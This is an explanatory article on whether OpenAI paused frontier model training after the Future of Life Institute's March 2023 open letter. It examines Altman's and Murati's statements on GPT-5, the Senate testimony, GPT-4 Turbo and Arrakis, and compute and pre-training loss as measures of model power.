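# Did OpenAI pause after the 2023 open letter? Altman's GPT-5 remark and the training that followed

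## What the letter asked OpenAI to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, its newest large language model, that same month. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training a successor, GPT-5, and would not for some time. Whether that amounts to a pause depends first on what FLI wanted OpenAI to stop.

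OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and later added a for-profit arm, which took billions of dollars from Microsoft. Elon Musk was a cofounder and the biggest early donor, and left the board in 2018, according to Kahn's Fortune report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). The physicist Max Tegmark and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn were among the founders of FLI, which dates from 2014. Musk signed the letter, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom FLI's staff had consulted while writing it. The letter was a request with no legal force, and had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March and more than 27,000 by early May.

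### How OpenAI trained GPT-4

A model like GPT-4 learns in two main stages. In pre-training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI did this mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run.

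Most of GPT-4's raw ability came from pre-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model did equally well on average before and after RLHF, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, adds that RLHF lowers exam performance unless the developers work to prevent it. But post-training improved the model in other ways. On TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common falsehoods, the pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, but much better after RLHF. The pre-trained model also needed careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer. A company that stopped all new pre-training could therefore still make its existing model much more useful through post-training.

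According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, and named the launch version gpt-4-0314 after that date. Between those dates, more than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI spent six months "iteratively aligning" it. Since that work included further training, "finished training" almost certainly means the end of pre-training. OpenAI may have used "training" in the same narrow sense in its later statements about what it was or was not training.

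GPT-4 was new to the public in March 2023, but OpenAI had finished pre-training it more than half a year earlier. The release date therefore doesn't show what OpenAI was using its computers for when the letter appeared.

### The request, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked labs to stop only the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It asked them to stop "immediately", which on a natural reading covers training runs already under way as well as those still being planned.

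The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed its letter to "all AI labs" and wanted the pause to include "all key actors". Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*, published on 31 March 2023, describes a very small pool of actors with the necessary capability. FLI believed that the leading labs would like a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. OpenAI could therefore have done its own part, but it could not have delivered the whole pause by itself.

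The letter asked for a pause of at least six months. It is dated 22 March 2023, so six months ended on 22 September 2023, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted the same way in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) and Fortune both reported the letter on 29 March, and six months from that day ended on 29 September. For a lab that paused later, the six months would have run from the day it paused. After the six months, FLI's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* concluded that "a pause never materialized". That judgement covers the industry as a whole, and FLI offered no evidence with it about OpenAI's training runs in particular.

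The letter also asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable", but Kahn immediately noted that it did not explain how verification would work. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who opposed the idea, argued that there was no realistic way to carry out a moratorium without government enforcement. The letter did call on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. But it listed tools for checking compliance, such as official tracking of large pools of computing power, among the reforms that developers and policymakers were to speed up in parallel with the pause. FLI was therefore asking for a verifiable pause before most of the means of verifying it existed. A lab could still have let outside auditors inspect its records, though FLI did not propose this.

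FLI wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write and put into practice shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks for AI-generated material and public money for safety research. FLI conceded in its FAQ that all this would take longer than six months. A company could have complied with the pause by leaving its largest computers idle until September, without doing the safety work the pause was meant for.

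The Future of Life Institute wrote in the letter that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and repeated in the FAQ that research could continue and systems already on the market could stay in use. It also wanted labs to work on making current systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". OpenAI could therefore keep selling and improving GPT-4 without going against the letter. Some critics thought this had the priorities backwards. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on Twitter that the real danger lay in existing models such as GPT-4, which companies were connecting to the internet and whose mistakes could harm people financially or physically.

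### What "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean

The letter does not define power. FLI responded to this complaint in its FAQ by saying that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting model's power. A pause could then apply, for example, to runs above some threshold, but FLI gave no figure. In the same FAQ, it described the pause as one on "models larger than GPT-4", which is slightly confusing because a model's size usually means the number of adjustable values inside it, not the compute used to train it.

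OpenAI's own results show why compute is a reasonable proxy. Before GPT-4 was finished, its researchers trained much smaller models by the same methods and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, and C is training compute. The constants a, b and c come from the fit. Because b is negative, the loss falls as compute grows, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, using models trained with up to a thousandth of its compute, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

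The curve holds only while the methods stay the same, so a limit on compute and a limit on capability can rule out different training runs. If GPT-4's compute is 1 unit and a lab finds a way to get the same result from half the computation, a run of 0.8 units with the new method would match a run of 1.6 with the old one. The 0.8 run would produce a model more capable than GPT-4 while staying under a compute limit set at GPT-4's level. A lab with poor data might instead exceed the compute limit by using 1.5 units and still produce a model weaker than GPT-4, which a capability limit would allow.

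Further post-training of GPT-4 might raise its scores while adding little compute. A strict limit on capability would at some point forbid that, although FLI had asked labs to make existing systems more accurate.

Compute is a more workable measure than capability for a promise made in advance, because a lab knows roughly how much computation it plans to use before it starts training, but can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. Forecasting those abilities only partly solves the problem. OpenAI reported that some remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. But capability is closer to what worried the signatories, who wrote of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

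OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders who wanted to set a threshold at GPT-4's level of compute therefore had to estimate that level. OpenAI knew the figure and could have applied the threshold to itself.

### OpenAI's February statement and the missing GPT-5

FLI based part of its case on OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman had published on 24 February 2023. The statement was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. FLI quoted that sentence in full and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

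The two positions were further apart than the reply suggests. OpenAI had written "may be important" and did not say when. It had also spoken of limiting the rate of growth, which would let each new model use modestly more compute than the last, whereas FLI wanted no training beyond GPT-4's level for six months. In the same statement, OpenAI defended releasing successively more powerful systems, arguing that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one. It did favour public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and it thought major governments should have insight into runs above a certain scale. None of this committed OpenAI to a pause in 2023, but the company had accepted that limits on training might one day be necessary.

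An early wording of the letter named GPT-5. In the last days of March, the software company Tanium quoted the request on its blog as covering systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". The parenthesis is absent from the version on FLI's website, and The Philadelphia Inquirer had already quoted the sentence without it on 29 March. Altman later objected that the claim that GPT-5 was being trained was false, as The Decoder (2023) reported. FLI does not explain the change in its FAQ. It mentions there that someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo lifted, but only to explain why false signatures had appeared. That leak might be how a draft came to circulate.

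The deletion did not change the scope of the request, because the general wording would still have covered a GPT-5 more powerful than GPT-4 if OpenAI had been training one. The deletion removed a factual claim about OpenAI. This is weak evidence about whether the claim was true, since FLI may have learned that it was wrong or may just have been unable to support it.

### Tests for a pause

OpenAI could have met some of FLI's conditions and not others, so the later evidence bears on four separate questions.

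1. Did OpenAI refrain? Between 22 March and 22 September 2023, did it carry out any training of a system more powerful than GPT-4, whether by compute or by capability?
2. Did it commit to refrain, publicly and for at least six months?
3. Could anyone outside the company check?
4. Did the letter cause the restraint, if there was any?

A company between two large training runs is refraining from such training without having promised to, and it can start again at any time. A chief executive's remark can make that restraint public, but verifying it requires more, such as an auditor with access or disclosed records of how the company used its computers.

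Whether the letter caused any pause is hardest to establish. The best evidence would be a training run that OpenAI had scheduled for the spring or summer of 2023 and then postponed because of the letter. If OpenAI was following its existing timetable, or waiting for chips, data or research results, the letter made no difference to its training, even if OpenAI did no training before 22 September that the letter had asked it to stop.

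## What OpenAI's leaders said about GPT-5, April to June 2023

OpenAI's leaders said several times that spring that the company was not training GPT-5, and twice that it had no plans to do so in the next six months, but they never promised the pause FLI had asked for. In early remarks to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by the Butler Eagle, Altman said the letter was "preaching to the choir" because OpenAI had been talking about these issues the loudest and for the longest. He added that the company had not started training GPT-5.

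### The exchange at MIT

Altman made the best-known denial on 13 April 2023, when he appeared by video at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) event on AI in business. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster, asked what he thought of the letter, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*.

Altman agreed with some of the letter. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) has the fullest version of the quotation: "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with." His example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had held back for more than six months after training to study its safety. (Gizmodo wrongly reports that OpenAI spent those six months on training.) But FLI wanted a delay in training, and OpenAI could release every model six months late and still train without a break.

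CNBC's report, which Newsio (2023) reposted, adds that Altman thought the safety bar had to rise as models became more capable, but didn't think the letter was "the optimal way to address it". His main complaint was that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He does not seem to have said which details were missing, and his wording does not rule out a pause. The complaint had some basis, but the most useful missing detail was GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI itself was withholding.

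Altman then brought up the early version of the letter, which described GPT-5 as already in training. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, and in that sense the letter was "sort of silly". His correction was fair, but FLI had already dropped the false claim, and he did not answer the request that remained. He did answer a rumour from February, when the bank Morgan Stanley used Nvidia's graphics-card sales to claim that GPT-5 training had begun, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Altman was in a much better position to know, since sales figures are a poor guide to which model a customer is training.

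He added that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out". The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which connect GPT-4 to the internet and other software. "Totally" is too strong, since FLI had asked labs to make existing systems safer. But Altman was right that there was a gap, because FLI had set no limit on giving GPT-4 new capabilities. His point is an odd defence of OpenAI, since it amounts to saying that the company was still making its product more capable in a way the letter allowed.

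The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023) called the denial "not a particularly meaningful statement". It argued that version numbers are largely marketing and that OpenAI might well release a GPT-4.5 first, as it had released GPT-3.5. A GPT-4.5 could easily be more powerful than GPT-4, so FLI's request would cover it even though Altman's denial would not. Some reports blurred this distinction. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) said that OpenAI was not training "a new version of GPT-4", a broader claim than anything in the words it quoted. Still, The Verge's judgment goes a bit far. GPT-5 was the obvious name for OpenAI's next very large model, so it was informative to hear that OpenAI was not yet training it.

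### The end of "giant, giant models"

At the same event, Altman said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that "We'll make them better in other ways", as Musto (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*. He meant the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, Altman compared the race for parameters to the chip industry's old race for clock speed, which is a poor measure of a modern phone's power. He thought parameter counts might still grow, but that developers should aim for capability, perhaps by combining several smaller models. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, suggests that cost was likely another motive, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million.

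If OpenAI's researchers doubted in the spring of 2023 that a bigger GPT-4 was the best next step, they had a technical reason, unrelated to FLI, to hold off on a larger run until they knew what the best step was.

It is not a reason to use less compute, though. For models of this kind, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text:

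C ≈ k × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and k is a constant. A model with half of GPT-4's parameters and four times its training text would need 0.5 × 4 = 2 times its compute. OpenAI could truthfully have described such a model as smaller than GPT-4, even though it would be well over a compute limit set at GPT-4's level. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA had already shown that smaller models can perform as well as larger ones through more data or better design. Altman's remark is therefore compatible with the kind of training run that FLI wanted to stop.

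### Murati puts a length on it

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, led its research, product and safety teams. In an interview with the Associated Press, which also ran as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, she repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and added that it had no plans to "in the next six months", a more specific period than Altman's "some time". Because she spoke after the letter came out, that period ended later than the six-month pause FLI had called for.

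Murati called some of the risks in the letter "completely valid", but said that some of its statements about GPT-4 or GPT-5 were "just plain untrue". She was presumably referring to the GPT-5 statement in the letter's early version. She did not identify a specific statement about GPT-4, but she denied that OpenAI had rushed the model out.

Murati also doubted that signing a letter was an effective way to coordinate the companies, but coordination was FLI's goal. OpenAI could have announced that it would not train GPT-5 for six months and invited its rivals to do the same. Murati said something close to the first part, as company news, but did not invite rivals to join.

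### Altman under oath

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The official record is the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Late in the hearing Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development", and asked whether they were right.

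Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had signed the letter, corrected Hawley. He said that about 27,000 people had signed, and that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research, only on "systems like GPT-5". Marcus was right that the request was much narrower than Hawley thought. But "systems like GPT-5" is a loose version of "more powerful than GPT-4", and it moved the discussion to the model that OpenAI could most easily say it wasn't training. Marcus didn't insist on the pause itself either. He had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and would rather hold back deployment to something like 100 million people until developers had made a good case that the system was safe.

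Hawley then asked Altman whether he would pause any further development for six months or longer. Altman again pointed to OpenAI's wait before releasing GPT-4. He then said the company was "not currently training what will be GPT-5" and added, "We don't have plans to do it in the next 6 months."

But he thought "the frame of the letter" was wrong. He said what mattered was audits, red teaming (experts trying to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model has to pass before training. He asked whether labs that stopped for six months would then stop for another six, or come up with some rules at that point. OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4 rather than adopt "a calendar-clock pause".

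This is a reasonable objection, since six months is an arbitrary number and a lab that had learned nothing by September could carry on. But FLI wanted labs to spend the six months writing shared standards of roughly this kind, so the two proposals are largely compatible. Hawley made a similar point to Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, who preferred prioritising ethics to pausing. He asked whether a pause wouldn't help people develop the protocols, and she answered that she was not sure how practical a pause was. Until outside standards existed, Altman's approach also left OpenAI to decide for itself when to train.

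Altman expected that OpenAI would at times find something it did not understand and would need to pause, "but we don't see that yet". When Hawley asked what he meant, Altman said he was talking about training, and that OpenAI saw nothing that would make it worried enough about creating something dangerous in the next training run to hold off. "But that may happen," he added. This matters at least as much as the denial about GPT-5 in judging whether OpenAI was pausing, because by Altman's sworn account, OpenAI was not holding off on training GPT-5 out of fear of the run itself.

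The rush transcript that Tech Policy Press published that day, Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, runs Altman's answer into Hawley's question, so Hawley appears to say that he has no plans to train GPT-5. Hendrix told readers to check quotations against the video. The Senate Judiciary Committee record separates the speakers and attributes all the quoted sentences to Altman. It also gives "But that may happen", which the rush transcript garbles, as a separate sentence.

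The senators who discussed a pause either opposed it or doubted it would happen. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried that foreign adversaries would keep going while the United States put its head in the sand. Cory Booker said that there was no body to enforce a pause and that "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems. Booker was speaking about the industry in general and offered no evidence about OpenAI's training, so his remark does not contradict Altman's testimony.

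### Reasons for the wait

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance than the letter Altman had criticised, so a lack of technical detail was probably not his only objection to that letter. The new statement was also much easier to sign, because it did not mention a pause or ask OpenAI to stop anything.

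Altman gave his fullest account of what OpenAI still had to do before GPT-5 on 7 June, at an Economic Times conference in Delhi. He said there was a lot of work to do first and "We are nowhere close to it." OpenAI was working on "the new ideas that we think we need for it", but was not close to starting, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI not training GPT-5 for now, will take a lot of time* (2023). That sounds like ordinary preparation, in which researchers look for better methods before the company pays for a very large run. It also means OpenAI was already working towards GPT-5 in the broad sense, even though it was not training the model.

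Altman also said that more safety audits were needed. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI CEO says GPT-5 training isn't happening yet* (2023) read this as a hint that concerns about AI had played some part in the delay. That is possible, but three weeks earlier he had told the Senate that OpenAI saw no danger that would stop the next run, so he may have meant that audits were just another preparation. Chips may also have been a constraint. At the same hearing, Altman had said that OpenAI was "so short on GPUs", the processors used to train and run models, that it would be better if people used its products less.

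An unsigned post on a cryptocurrency blog, Boxmining's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Discusses AI's Impact on Jobs During India Visit*, says Altman denied in India that the letter had delayed GPT-5. The post is very weak evidence because it doesn't quote him saying so. The reasons he gave on record in Delhi were new ideas, more work and more audits, and he did not credit FLI with any of them.

On 22 June Altman answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing. They had not asked about GPT-5, and he did not mention it. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. He also wrote that a safety board at OpenAI gave extra scrutiny to models likely to be significantly more capable than those already deployed, often because they used much greater computing resources. Models with technical features similar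 to deployed ones did not go to the board, though OpenAI might still test them. OpenAI used this process to decide what to deploy. At the hearing Altman had spoken of standards that a model must pass before training, but his written answers describe no such test at OpenAI.

### A report, a forecast and a promise

When Altman said "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5", he was making a factual claim that was either true or false that day. "Won't for some time" is a forecast, or at most a statement of intent, and it is almost impossible to prove wrong because it has no end date. Neither Altman nor Murati promised anything about GPT-5. A promise not to train it would have bound them even if they later changed their minds.

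The six-month statements were also weaker than they sound, because having no plans to train a model doesn't rule out making them later. If OpenAI's researchers had found their new ideas in June, and the company had then scheduled a run and started it in August, Altman's testimony in May would still have been true. If OpenAI had decided in May not to train, it would have had to reverse that decision to start the run. If it had promised not to train, it would have broken its word, and FLI could have said so.

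Altman and Murati also spoke only of GPT-5, while FLI had asked labs not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI chooses its models' names, and it did not release one as GPT-5 until August 2025. Training a model more powerful than GPT-4 under another name would not have made their statements false.

There are good reasons to take the statements more seriously than this. Knowingly lying to Congress under oath is a crime, and if "we don't have plans" was false when Altman said it, emails, budgets or a former employee could show that. A very large training run also takes a lot of preparation, so a company with no plans for one in mid-May is unlikely to be far into it by September. The statements also cover FLI's six months, which came to 184 days. Altman's forecast covered the 129 days (70%) left on 16 May, and the 13 April denial addressed the earlier part. Murati's interview and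 the Delhi remarks agree with the testimony, though all of these statements come from two executives of the same company.

The testimony is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in May, and fairly good evidence that it would not start before FLI's deadline. It is much weaker evidence about other models, and it did not bind the company. In November, three days short of six months after the hearing, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, which his Senate testimony had not ruled out.

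## What OpenAI built on GPT-4, including GPT-4 Turbo

While Altman and Murati were saying that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, the company was very probably training something else. OpenAI disclosed little about how it made the models it released between the letter and May 2024, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks and clues in the models.

### Arrakis

Late in 2022, after GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI's engineers began work on a model codenamed Arrakis, according to The Information, a technology news outlet that broke the story in October 2023. OpenAI wanted Arrakis to run ChatGPT more cheaply. A quick success would also have shown Microsoft how fast OpenAI could produce large language models while the two companies were finishing a $10 billion deal. But by the middle of 2023 OpenAI had scrapped the launch because the model didn't run as efficiently as expected. The failure apparently disappointed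 some Microsoft executives, according to *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* (Meyer, 2023).

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* draws on the same reporting and gives more technical detail. OpenAI wanted a model with GPT-4's abilities that cost less to run, so it made part of the model sparse. A sparse model needs less computation for each answer because it processes each piece of text with only some of its parameters, while an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. Training began in the spring of 2023. The team soon saw that the model wasn't performing well enough and spent a month on fixes, and then OpenAI's leaders ended the project. It is unclear why an approach that had worked in early tests failed in the larger model.

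OpenAI cancelled a large training project, Arrakis, within months of the letter, reportedly because the model was disappointing. This wasn't a pause, since OpenAI would presumably have put the model into ChatGPT if it had worked. FLI hadn't asked labs to stop this kind of project anyway, because OpenAI was trying to match GPT-4 rather than beat it. The researchers then turned to a version of GPT-4 that would respond faster.

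If anything, Arrakis is evidence against a pause. If the spring date is right, OpenAI was training a new large language model within weeks of the letter, and perhaps on the day Altman told the MIT audience it was not training GPT-5. Both can be true because the denials covered only GPT-5, not other models. But the account comes from anonymous insiders, and "spring" is a loose date.

### GPT-4 Turbo

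The main source on GPT-4 Turbo is *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), which OpenAI published on 6 November for its developer conference. OpenAI called the model "the next generation" of GPT-4 and released it as a preview. The Decoder had guessed that the faster GPT-4 OpenAI's researchers turned to after Arrakis was the June 2023 version, but GPT-4 Turbo fits the description at least as well.

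GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens at once, or more than 300 pages of text. (A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one.) The largest version of GPT-4 had managed 32,000. The new model also knew about world events up to April 2023, and OpenAI charged much less for it:

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Text sent to the model | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 8,000-token version | $0.03 | $0.06 |
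| GPT-4, 32,000-token version | $0.06 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $0.01 | $0.03 |

A developer who sent 6,000 tokens and got 1,000 back would have paid 24 cents with the version of GPT-4 that had the smaller context window, and 9 cents with GPT-4 Turbo.

OpenAI also described GPT-4 Turbo as "more capable", saying it was better at tasks that require carefully following instructions and more accurate when calling functions in other software. It gave no test scores to support this. The announcement's only such figure, a 38% improvement at producing text in a required format, is for the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo.

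OpenAI left out the parameter count, the training compute and the training dates. It also didn't say whether it had started from GPT-4 or trained a new model from scratch.

The best evidence of when OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo is the model's knowledge cutoff of April 2023, 19 months after the September 2021 date that OpenAI's technical report gave for the end of most of GPT-4's pre-training data. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it did some of the training in or after April 2023, when the letter was already out. It must have finished by early November, and it presumably needed time for testing. The six-month pause FLI asked for would have ended only 45 days before the launch, so much of the training probably took place during those six months.

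This probably took more than post-training. Post-training can teach a model some facts, but adding 19 months of world events would normally take pre-training on a lot of new text. OpenAI may have pre-trained a new model, or it may have continued pre-training GPT-4. It clearly knew how to continue pre-training, because in the same announcement it offered selected customers their own versions of GPT-4 with "additional domain specific pre-training". So there is good reason to think OpenAI did some pre-training after the letter, but very little evidence about how much.

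### Did GPT-4 Turbo cross FLI's line?

FLI had suggested compute as a measure of power. If OpenAI continued pre-training GPT-4, whether the result counts as more powerful than GPT-4 depends on which compute is included. Suppose GPT-4 took 1 unit of compute and OpenAI then added 0.1. The new run used only a tenth of GPT-4's compute, but the finished system used 1.1 units in total, slightly more than GPT-4. FLI had referred to the computation used in a training run, which favours counting only the 0.1. But then a lab could go as far past GPT-4 as it liked through a series of small runs.

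If OpenAI trained a new model from scratch, the price cut suggests that it was smaller or sparser than GPT-4. Because compute depends on parameters times training text, a model using a third of GPT-4's parameters would need more than three times GPT-4's text to exceed GPT-4's compute:

⅓ × 3 = 1

That is quite possible. A company with many millions of users has good reason to train a small model for a long time, since it pays for the extra training once and saves money on every answer. Prices are also a poor guide to a model's size, because OpenAI could have accepted a lower margin or run the same model more efficiently.

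Nobody outside OpenAI can say which side of the line GPT-4 Turbo fell on, because outside estimates of where the line was are too uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, has put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, but it didn't have OpenAI's own figure and could easily be off by a factor of two. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of the rival company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimated the compute used to train its Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

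Read literally, the letter's call to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 seems to cover GPT-4 Turbo, since OpenAI described it as more capable. But that was a sales claim, which may have rested largely on the model's longer context and better handling of instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo was hardly the sort of leap that worried the letter's signatories. FLI had also encouraged labs to make existing systems more accurate and reliable, which describes a fair part of what OpenAI announced.

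### GPT-4o and work on reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. The blogger thezvi (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and a model learns to work with one particular set of them, so the change suggests that OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4o from scratch or close to it. It doesn't show when that training took place, and OpenAI had almost eight months between the end of the six-month pause FLI called for and the release.

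OpenAI also worked on reasoning during the six months. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a May 2023 paper, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the pre-trained GPT-4 to judge each step of a mathematical solution. They then had a model attempt each problem many times and used the judge to pick the best attempt. This method solved 78% of a sample of problems from a hard mathematics benchmark. It made GPT-4 much better at mathematics without a larger pre-training run, and a compute limit at GPT-4's level would probably not have prevented it.

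In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Data OpenAI published two years later show how much this kind of training could add.

### Compute as a measure, three years later

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He wanted AI developers to use this measure in shared safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigns to the true next token, "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a text, then average the negative logarithms:

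loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct i-th token. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets some of these losses beside Anthropic's scores for the same models on an index that combines many capability tests:

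| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four models and still scores below o1 and o3. A limit on pre-training loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

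In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), raised three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a good loss figure. And a cap on pre-training might push labs into heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan suspects is more dangerous, though he considers his evidence preliminary.

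*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. On thezvi's reading, there was little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

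This makes it less likely that OpenAI secretly trained a far stronger successor to GPT-4 during FLI's six months and then released it under a modest name, but it doesn't rule it out. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The chart also doesn't show how much compute each model took, and Raschka would have liked to see the losses plotted against compute. A small model that OpenAI trained for a very long time could have the same loss as GPT-4 despite using more compute.

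The later evidence also weakens FLI's assumption that compute is a good proxy for power. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced at the time, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-4, these far more capable models used less than five times its compute. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to better algorithms, and thinks total training compute now reflects a model's ability much less well than its pre-training loss does. But he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs also need it to run experiments and generate training data. His figures may not apply fully to OpenAI, since IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

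Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide similar evidence. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with the same pre-training loss. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to companies like OpenAI. If it does, a cap on pre-training would at most halve the speed of progress.

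FLI's proposal made more sense in 2023 than these results suggest, because reasoning models had not yet arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, after which the best capability scores rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. A limit on total compute would also have counted reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would not. Still, OpenAI could have kept every pre-training run at or below GPT-4's compute for six months and continued the reasoning work that later led to o1.

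## When training of the next frontier model began, and why then

In an interview published on 13 November 2023, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told the Financial Times that the company was working on GPT-5. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) covered the interview the same day, and Today in the Markets reposted the full text as *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build ‘superintelligence’*. Altman gave no release date. He said that predicting the model's new abilities was a guessing game "until we go train that model", which implies that OpenAI had started the project but not the main training run.

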